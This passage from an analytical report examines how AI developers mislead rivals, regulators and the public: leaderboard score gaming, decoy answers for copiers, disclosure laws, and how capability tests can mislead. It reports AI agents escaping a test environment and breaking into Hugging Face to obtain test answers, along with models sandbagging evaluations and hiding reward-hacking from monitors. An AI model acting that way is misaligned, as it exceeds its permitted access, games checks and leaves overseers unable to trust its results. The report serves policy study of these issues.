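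When a model can break into server software, the countermeasure is a patch. A state that plans to use the flaw loses its weapon when everyone installs the patch, but a developer that doesn't intend to attack anyone should welcome that. The strongest military reason for concealment, preventing countermeasures, therefore doesn't apply to such a developer, though it still has to worry about thieves and about attackers who exploit the flaw before it is patched.

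Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also describes how a state can reveal part of a capability so that competitors waste resources on countermeasures "based upon an incomplete grasp" of it. A developer could similarly publish promising early results from a method it already knows is a dead end, so that a rival spends a year on it. Even if every published number were correct, the publication would be a half-truth, and university researchers would waste the year as well.

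### Overstating: missiles and leaderboards

Exaggeration can provoke the competition it is supposed to discourage. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the Soviets hoped the Americans would give up if they thought they were far behind. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

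AI companies usually exaggerate for a more ordinary reason: to look better than their competitors. A well-documented case is Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025. One of the models, Maverick, quickly took second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* reported that Meta's press release highlighted Maverick's score of 1417, which put it above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

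Voters had judged a version that Meta had customised to appeal to them, not the model it released. The word "Experimental" in the version's name hinted at this, but Arena's organisers wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to found a competing company and may have been somewhat bitter, but his remark agrees with what Arena had found.

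Voters really did prefer the answers that earned the score of 1417, but people wrongly took the score to describe the product. Although Meta had no enemy to confuse, this looks more like misdirection than denial in the Army's four-level scheme.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, then showed another way companies could get flattering scores. They examined data from two million comparisons and found that Arena let developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, and Reka, a small startup, tested one.

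Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if the models are identical, because every score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

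How much a company gains from this is disputed. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its real data, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

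That last reply misses the point, since a company that picks its best score is exploiting luck within the margin of error. By a rough calculation, if a company tested 27 identical models, each with a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. This is enough to move a model up several places, but it is far less than 100 points. Arena is right that fresh votes would gradually remove the error.

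Arena's better argument is that private tests help companies find their best model, which benefits users. This is true if the company then releases that model. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped the question of picking the highest score, and also observed that hiding the other scores deprives people of useful information. A company that reached 1400 on its first attempt is probably better at building models than one that needed 27. (Singh and most of the other researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard, so they weren't neutral either.)

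Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. A score from anonymous testing stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. These rules address substitutions like Maverick's and most of the luck.

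Developers may still test several versions anonymously and receive the scores in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Arena also has more reason than before to keep developers happy. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million from selling detailed evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses.

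### Understating

A developer might instead play down its abilities so that rivals relax. The race model doesn't include deception, but it suggests that this could easily go wrong. If a company that is well ahead pretends to be only slightly ahead, its rival may think it can catch up by cutting corners. The rival relaxes only if the company understates its abilities so much that the rival believes it has a comfortable lead. A false score on a hacking or weapons test would also mislead people trying to judge whether the model was safe.

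Companies can also understate their costs. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for training its V3 model. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek copied from American models.

The criticism is only partly convincing. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure covered the official training run but not earlier research and experiments. Most of the American models on the agencies' list came out after that report, published in December 2024, so DeepSeek cannot have copied them to build the model whose cost it reported. Still, many people took $5.6 million as the price of building a competitive model. Anyone who did would have underestimated DeepSeek's spending and overestimated its efficiency, which could have reassured some rivals and alarmed others.

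### Decoys for copiers

In the leaked Claude Code source, the blogger alex000kim (2026) found a setting that makes Anthropic's server add descriptions of non-existent tools to the instructions that accompany a user's request. A company that recorded this traffic to train its own model would also train it on these fake descriptions. Trend Micro, a security company, also reported the feature. The setting is off by default in the code that the blogger jamesheal reproduced, so the leak shows that Anthropic built this decoy but not that it ever used it.

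The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI now similarly advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to make copying less worthwhile. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent.

The argument for the file of useless numbers that a developer might leave for a thief also supports giving copiers altered answers, since a copier has obtained access by fraud and has no claim to a useful answer. But no honest person has reason to open the file, while an altered answer goes to somebody who looks like a customer. Copiers deliberately spread their requests over many accounts and resellers, and some of the people using those resellers are presumably just looking for a lower price. If the developer mistook a hospital technician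 for a copier, the technician could receive a slightly wrong answer about a server, with no sign that it was wrong.

A decoy can reach innocent people even when the developer sends it only to a copier. If the copier trains a model on the altered answers and sells it, the customers get the errors too. Fake tool descriptions are fairly harmless, since a call to a nonexistent tool will usually just fail. Subtly wrong advice about medicine or security would be much worse. A developer that is confident an account is fraudulent can close it without deceiving anyone. The case for a decoy is strongest when the copier keeps opening new accounts after the developer closes old ones, and the false material could not hurt anyone who relied on it.

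### Whether misleading a rival is fair competition

The usual defence of bluffing is that everyone in the game does it. A poker player who pretends to have a good hand has not wronged the other players, who agreed to a game in which anyone may bluff. AI companies employ experts to study their rivals' announcements and presumably don't believe everything they read. A company that wastes money because it trusted a rival's boast has been careless.

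This defence works only if everyone who hears the bluff has agreed to play the game. Meta's rivals saw Maverick's score, but so did businesses choosing a model, investors valuing the company and officials trying to understand how quickly AI was improving. A business that picked Maverick for its ranking had not agreed to play, and it received a model that writes differently from the one the voters liked. Even if the company meant the false score only for rivals, other people reading the leaderboard could not tell.

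A developer could try to avoid this by lying to its rival in private, perhaps by letting a forged memo reach the rival's engineers. The lie could still harm members of the public who never hear it. A company that wrongly believes it is losing may skip safety tests, as the race models predict, and this could lead to a disaster. Private lies also tend to spread. The rival might in good faith repeat the false claim to its investors or to a regulator.

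Publishing a false score and sending the regulator the correct one in confidence doesn't work either, because the regulator would have to contradict the company or help deceive everyone else.

Private channels are much more useful for sharing true information that a developer doesn't want to publish. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous line of work. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer, but only when the gap between the two falls within certain ranges. It would be hard to strike if the laggard suspected the discoveries were decoys.

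Another reply to the worry about bystanders is that false-advertising law already forbids the most harmful bluffs. In the United States, the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor that misrepresents the nature, characteristics or qualities of its products in commercial advertising or promotion. The company suing generally has to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. Under the law, misleading customers is therefore not a legitimate way to beat a competitor, whatever the advertiser intended.

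This protection has gaps. Courts usually excuse vague boasts such as "our smartest model yet". A forged memo doesn't count as advertising, and a remark about an unreleased model usually doesn't either. Customers cannot sue under that part of the Act, although the Federal Trade Commission can act on their behalf against deceptive business practices. A competitor that has been exaggerating its own scores may also prefer not to sue.

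Apart from any legal liability, lying to rivals could make it harder to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic argues in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that an arrangement to prevent an industry-wide race to the bottom should be "legible and verifiable". Developers would have to show one another, or a government, how capable their models were and whether development had slowed. A company that had planted false scores could expect its rivals to demand much more intrusive checks before they slowed down too.

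## What the law lets developers withhold from regulators and the public

Several laws require an AI developer to tell a government agency or the public about a dangerous capability. Such a requirement is called a duty to disclose. Without one, a developer can normally withhold the information as long as it doesn't make false or misleading statements. Each duty is owed to a particular audience, so a developer may be free to withhold a test result from the public but have to report it to a state office.

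### What California makes developers publish

The main American law on the subject is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (full text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

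A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and limits them, and must then follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Whenever it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

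The law doesn't specify how good the tests must be or how detailed the summaries must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. If a developer's model broke into servers in its second round of testing, and that test was part of a catastrophic risk assessment, the developer would have to summarise the result when it released the model, but could do so in one sentence.

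Many dangerous capabilities don't meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. To qualify, a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. If a criminal gang directed a model to break into hospital servers, the attack might not count, because people would be supervising it. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in December probably don't count either.

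### Reports that only the state sees

SB 53 doesn't require a public report on the risks of an individual model that a company uses only internally, and lending the model to outside evaluators doesn't count as releasing it. A large developer must, however, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

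The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, but the report doesn't have to include anything from the summaries. The law lets officials pass information from incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't cover the summaries. State officials may therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model and have no clear authority to warn the people it threatens.

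Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These requirements may not cover incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role five days later. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in.

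Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider it arguable whether the attack met the first two conditions, and they think the last is the hardest to meet because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They point out that officials often can't know whether an incident meets such conditions until they receive a report about it. Even a mandatory report has to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

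### Redactions and misleading statements

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the permitted reasons allow, and keep the original for five years.

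The phrase "as far as those concerns permit" is necessary because the label on a redaction would sometimes reveal the secret. For example, "method for attacking a common encryption standard" would help a codebreaker know where to look. But the phrase is easy to abuse, because a company can use the same reasoning to label any bad result "security information." The law also has no procedure for an official to compare the redacted document with the original, so the Attorney General would need a reason to investigate before anyone saw the missing passage.

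The rules on false statements are stricter. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its own framework. Because the ban covers misleading statements, a company can't defend a half-truth by showing that it was literally true. The ban also protects people who have never bought shares, unlike the securities rule on half-truths.

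The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a spokesman sincerely says that a model poses no catastrophic hacking risk, but never asked the testers, who had found one, his statement probably fails the second condition. This makes the ban wider than most definitions of deception, which require an intent to mislead.

A violation of SB 53 carries a fine of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. Even the smallest company in the "large" category takes in more than $1 million a day in revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 but can't be fined under it.

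Before a model's release, the law generally allows its developer to withhold information about it but not to make false statements. For example, the developer may refuse to tell a reporter what the model can do, but it may not falsely deny a catastrophic risk. When it releases the model, the developer must also publish the results of its risk assessments, even if it has learned nothing new about the model.

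### New York, the European Union and Washington

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The original would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement drops that ban and focuses on disclosure.

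New York's RAISE Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, and its redaction rules are similar to California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*.

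Incident reports and internal-use assessments are also exempt from New York's public records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they share a report, while New York's officials may choose whether to consider them. New York's law also provides for further rules, which could close gaps like the one Arnold and Llerena found.

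The European Union's AI Act demands more of developers but gives the public less information. It requires a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe to publish a summary of the training data and to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. If a model poses a "systemic risk", the company must also assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model may pose such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

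The European rules penalise incomplete answers. If the Commission asks a developer for information, it can fine the company for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", or for not complying with the request. A developer that is asked for all its hacking results and sends only the first round has broken the law, even if every number is true and nothing it wrote implies the list is complete. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

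A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each systemic-risk model, redacted only where national security law requires it. They have to publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require them to mark what they have removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

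Regulators can demand so much information because they have to keep it confidential. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. Arnold and Llerena note that it also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A hospital in Lyon has no right to read the report and must rely on officials in Brussels to act on it.

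| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What the public receives | What only officials receive | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments on release | Summaries on internal use, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
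| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models, with fines available since August 2026 | Summary of training data, and some safety summaries under the code | Technical documentation, safety reports, incident reports | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order doesn't repeal those laws.

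A House draft in June proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would do the same and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By 16 November, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

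### Lying to federal officials

Whatever happens to the state laws, developers are still subject to Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, a much older statute that makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. It covers statements that are volunteered or not made under oath. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

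The statute also covers anyone who "falsifies, conceals, or covers up by any trick, scheme, or device a material fact". Courts generally require prosecutors to show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. Without that requirement, the wording would seem to make most operations security against a regulator a crime.

*United States v. Safavian* (2008) involved a federal official who asked his agency's ethics office whether he could accept a flight to Scotland for a golf trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. He did not mention that Abramoff was seeking his help with property the agency controlled. Prosecutors argued that once he began describing the situation, he had to include all the relevant facts. A federal appeals court disagreed and overturned his convictions for concealment, because no specific rule required him to disclose those facts. A second jury later convicted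 him of making false statements, a charge that doesn't depend on a duty to disclose.

The decision suggests that the half-truth rule does not apply everywhere. Suppose a developer voluntarily tells a federal agency that its model found no serious flaws in the first round of testing, but leaves out the second. If no rule requires the company to report both rounds, it may not have committed criminal concealment. Many courts also accept literal truth as a defence to a charge of making a false statement. If a legally binding form required the results of every round, leaving out the second could be a crime. A well-drafted form may therefore help a regulator more than a general expectation of candour.

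Section 1001 would not usually apply to reports that a developer sends to California or New York, because those are state matters. If a company lied to the NSA, its employees could go to prison, whereas the same lie to California's emergency office could bring a fine of at most $1 million.

### What Boeing didn't tell the training officials

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the United States. The case concerned MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had originally told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS operated only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre.

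In about November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots discovered that MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, could now operate at low speeds as well. They did not tell the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. The group removed all mention of MCAS from its report on the aircraft, and manuals and training materials for US airlines also left it out. The software activated before crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed a total of 346 people.

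The original description was true until Boeing changed the software. After that, its pilots could mislead the FAA mainly by leaving the description uncorrected. A developer would be in much the same position if it told a regulator that its model couldn't find serious flaws, then gave the model better tools and discovered that it could. Its earlier statement would have been honest when made, but the regulator would still be relying on it.

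According to the Justice Department, other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the change. Those officials were judging whether the aircraft was airworthy, not how to train its pilots, so the disclosure did not clear the company. Similarly, an AI developer does not satisfy a duty to report a dangerous model to California's Office of Emergency Services by briefing the NSA about it.

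The Boeing case is a limited precedent. The company settled, so no court decided whether withholding the information would have been fraud by itself, and prosecutors accused the pilots of misleading statements and half-truths as well as omissions. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the pilots, the only employee prosecutors had charged. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 after the government made a new agreement with the company. Still, the settlement shows that prosecutors were willing to treat concealing information from a safety regulator as a way of defrauding it. No federal agency certifies AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft, so a developer has fewer occasions to commit the same offence.

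### California against OpenAI

In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). But only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and his first major case against OpenAI relied on older laws.

On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The office's *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the Unfair Competition Law as deliberately broad, covering unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

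California's suit accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

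SB 53 seems well suited to that last allegation, since it requires a large developer to follow its published framework. But its penalty clause provides only for fines. California also wants a court to stop the conduct and make OpenAI give up money it gained from it, and the Unfair Competition Law allows both. The fine under that law is $2,500 per violation, but the total depends on how a court counts violations, and a company may have repeated a misleading assurance many times.

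Besides accusing OpenAI of misleading the public, California accuses it of withholding information from the Attorney General. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company then refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI could lawfully have refused to give a reporter most of this information, but a subpoena creates a duty to answer unless the company persuades a court to narrow or cancel it. Clearly marking the redactions would not satisfy that duty.

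OpenAI has had little chance to answer these allegations in court. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. OpenAI may be right that it was singled out, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins during tests of their own models, but that doesn't address the claim that OpenAI described its safeguards misleadingly.

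Other states are also pressing the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states wanted OpenAI to explain the July incident. Action News Jax reported that Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that they promoted ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Florida also accuses the company of suppressing internal warnings.

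### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

While states were demanding more disclosure, the federal government drew up a voluntary framework for testing and reviewing frontier models before release. The White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies on 4 August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the framework, but that the administration did not plan to publish it.

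Nolan's account of the framework's contents therefore comes largely from news reports and people familiar with the discussions. A developer may give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before launch. The framework covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but one of Nolan's sources said neither of the last two terms was clearly defined. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be exempt. During the review, the government would log access to the model in detail and limit its use by the developer's own staff. An order President Trump signed in June had put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models qualify, and allowed the process for measuring them to be classified.

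Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who takes the opposite view of such rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight belonged in a civilian agency, where people could see and question it. Smaller companies worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from large companies.

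A Semafor columnist acknowledged that secret government reviews of AI models don't inspire confidence, and that drug approvals and car safety tests aren't done this way. But he argued that the government isn't hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He thought the reviews mainly give officials a head start in understanding new capabilities, some of which could be useful for cyberattacks and defence, and that the government would want to keep those private anyway.

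This defence is a stronger reason to keep the results secret than to keep the rules secret. If the rules are still rudimentary, publishing them would reveal little. A hostile government might gain from seeing the exact hacking tasks in a test, and developers could train their models to pass them. It is much harder to see what a hostile government would gain from knowing the definition of "state-of-the-art" or the length of the review. Drug regulators publish their standards while protecting manufacturers' trade secrets, and the White House could do the same.

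Secret rules also make a developer's silence harder to interpret. When a company releases a model without mentioning a government review, outsiders can't tell whether the framework exempted the model, the company declined to submit it, or the review found something alarming. If the criteria were public, outsiders could at least tell whether the model was exempt.

A voluntary framework probably creates no legal duty of the kind the court required in *Safavian*. Companies that take part must not lie to the reviewers, but they may be able to leave out an inconvenient test without committing criminal concealment. The public can't read the framework, so it can't find out whether the framework asks for that test.

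### Whether liability makes developers say less

Developers can object that, under laws against misleading statements, a long system card gives prosecutors more to search for mistakes than a short one. Securities law already makes it safer to omit a subject than to describe it incompletely. Arnold and Llerena warn that, while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. OpenAI's lawyers may well wish the company had made fewer assurances about safety, now that a complaint against it is based partly on them.

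Some of that silence would be welcome, since the public is better off without claims a company can't support, such as that it watches its experimental models constantly. The good-faith exception in SB 53 should also protect a developer that tested carefully, reported what it found, and turned out to be wrong. A fine of $1 million is unlikely to determine what a company with billions in revenue puts in a system card, though the cost and embarrassment of an investigation might.

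A more serious worry is that companies will replace precise statements with vague ones. "Staff monitor every test around the clock" is useful because someone could disprove it if it were false, but a cautious lawyer will prefer "We take security seriously," which is nearly impossible to disprove. A rule that punishes only misleading statements can therefore make disclosures less informative without making them shorter.

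Requiring answers to specific questions would reduce that problem. SB 53 does some of this by making large developers summarise the results of their risk assessments, but it sets no minimum for the assessments. As Arnold and Llerena point out, this kind of reporting duty gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them badly. The law would work better if it required every large developer to run a few specified tests and to report, for each one, whether it had finished the test, what it had found, and what it was withholding.

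The states' power to require such answers is in dispute. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged another California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, xAI argues that this information is a trade secret and that forcing the company to publish it takes its property without compensation. xAI also invokes the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A district court ruled against xAI's request, and the case is now before the Ninth Circuit, according to the Open Markets Institute, which supports the law.

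SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade-secret argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets, but the free-speech argument could apply to any law that requires a company to publish something. If xAI wins broadly, states might still be able to punish misleading statements but be much less able to require informative ones, and developers would then have even more reason to say little.

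## How capability tests can mislead, and how outsiders can check them

A law against misleading statements covers what a developer writes about a test, but the test itself can produce a reassuring result without anyone writing a false sentence. People at the company make choices at every stage from planning a test to publishing its result, and outsiders normally see only what the company publishes.

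### From the test plan to the system card

The developer of the model that can break into servers could avoid having a result to hide by never running a hacking test. Skipping the test would conceal the capability from everyone, including the developer. If the developer then wrote in the system card that "we found no evidence of serious hacking ability", most readers would wrongly assume that someone had tested for it.

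Weak elicitation is harder to spot because it produces a real score. Suppose the model breaks into a given server on one attempt in ten. Testers who allow one attempt per server will report a success rate of 10 per cent. If attempts are independent, the rate rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, with ten attempts per server, and to more than 99 per cent with fifty. All three figures are accurate, but a criminal can try as often as he likes, so the last is the most useful to a hospital judging its risk. A developer whose card gives only "10 per cent on a single attempt" is withholding the higher figures, and one who writes that "the model usually fails" is presenting the test's limit on attempts as a limit of the model.

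Safety filters can lower a score in the same way. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in July 2026, it switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. That was a sound way to test them, although the agents escaped during this test and attacked Hugging Face. A developer that leaves the filters on can fairly say it is testing the product its customers will use, but the score is little guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief could run the model without the filters.

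People who control a model's training can also make it underperform on a test, and this may happen without anyone intending it. Evaluators look for signs of underperformance, but their methods are imperfect. Hochberg describes an early example from much simpler software. The researcher Charles Ofria tried to eliminate digital organisms that copied themselves faster than their parents did, but the survivors evolved, without anyone planning it, to recognise his test and stop copying while it ran. A developer that deliberately made a model underperform in this way would be planting a false signal, even if it reported the score accurately.

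Developers choose which test results to publish. Companies have picked their best scores for leaderboards, but with dangerous capabilities they are tempted to pick the lowest. If testers ran five hacking tests and the developer reports only the two that the model failed, the developer is telling a half-truth. Publishing none of the five and saying nothing about hacking is only keeping a secret, unless the developer has a duty to disclose.

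### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen provided a clear example of how tests can mislead when it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained in September 2015 that the software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. During a laboratory test, a car's wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers. When the software detected a test, it ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

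The laboratories' readings were all correct, but the test conditions were designed to deceive by being unlike any real journey. Regulators would have found nothing wrong however long they checked the figures.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the problem while trying to show that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed near or below the limit on the road.

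The engineers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to using the software until September 2015. Until then it blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for an update that did not solve the problem. It confessed only after regulators refused to approve the next year's diesels without an explanation. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen said the software was in about 11 million worldwide. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges in the United States and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

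The engineers needed a car they could obtain and drive, and the regulators needed the power to refuse certification, which Volkswagen feared. Outsiders can similarly test a released AI model under conditions its developer did not choose, within the limits of customer access. They can't test a model that the company uses only internally, and no American regulator can refuse to certify such a model.

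### When cheating stops showing up

A developer can also publish a misleading result in good faith. Suppose a model learning to write code sometimes cheats by rewriting the tests that check its work. The developer uses a monitor, often a second AI model, to inspect the first model's actions or reasoning, and withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. Detections then fall. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, asks how the developer would know whether the cheating had stopped or had only become harder to detect.

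His mathematical model gives the AI four options on each task. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that nobody can solve the task. Completing a task earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task costs *e*, cheating costs *k*, and concealing it costs a further *c*. The monitor detects open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with a lower probability, *d*ₖ. Some tasks have no honest solution, and *w* is the probability the AI assigns to the current task being one of them. Once the penalty is in place, the average payoffs are:

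- honest work: (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*)
- open cheating: 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*
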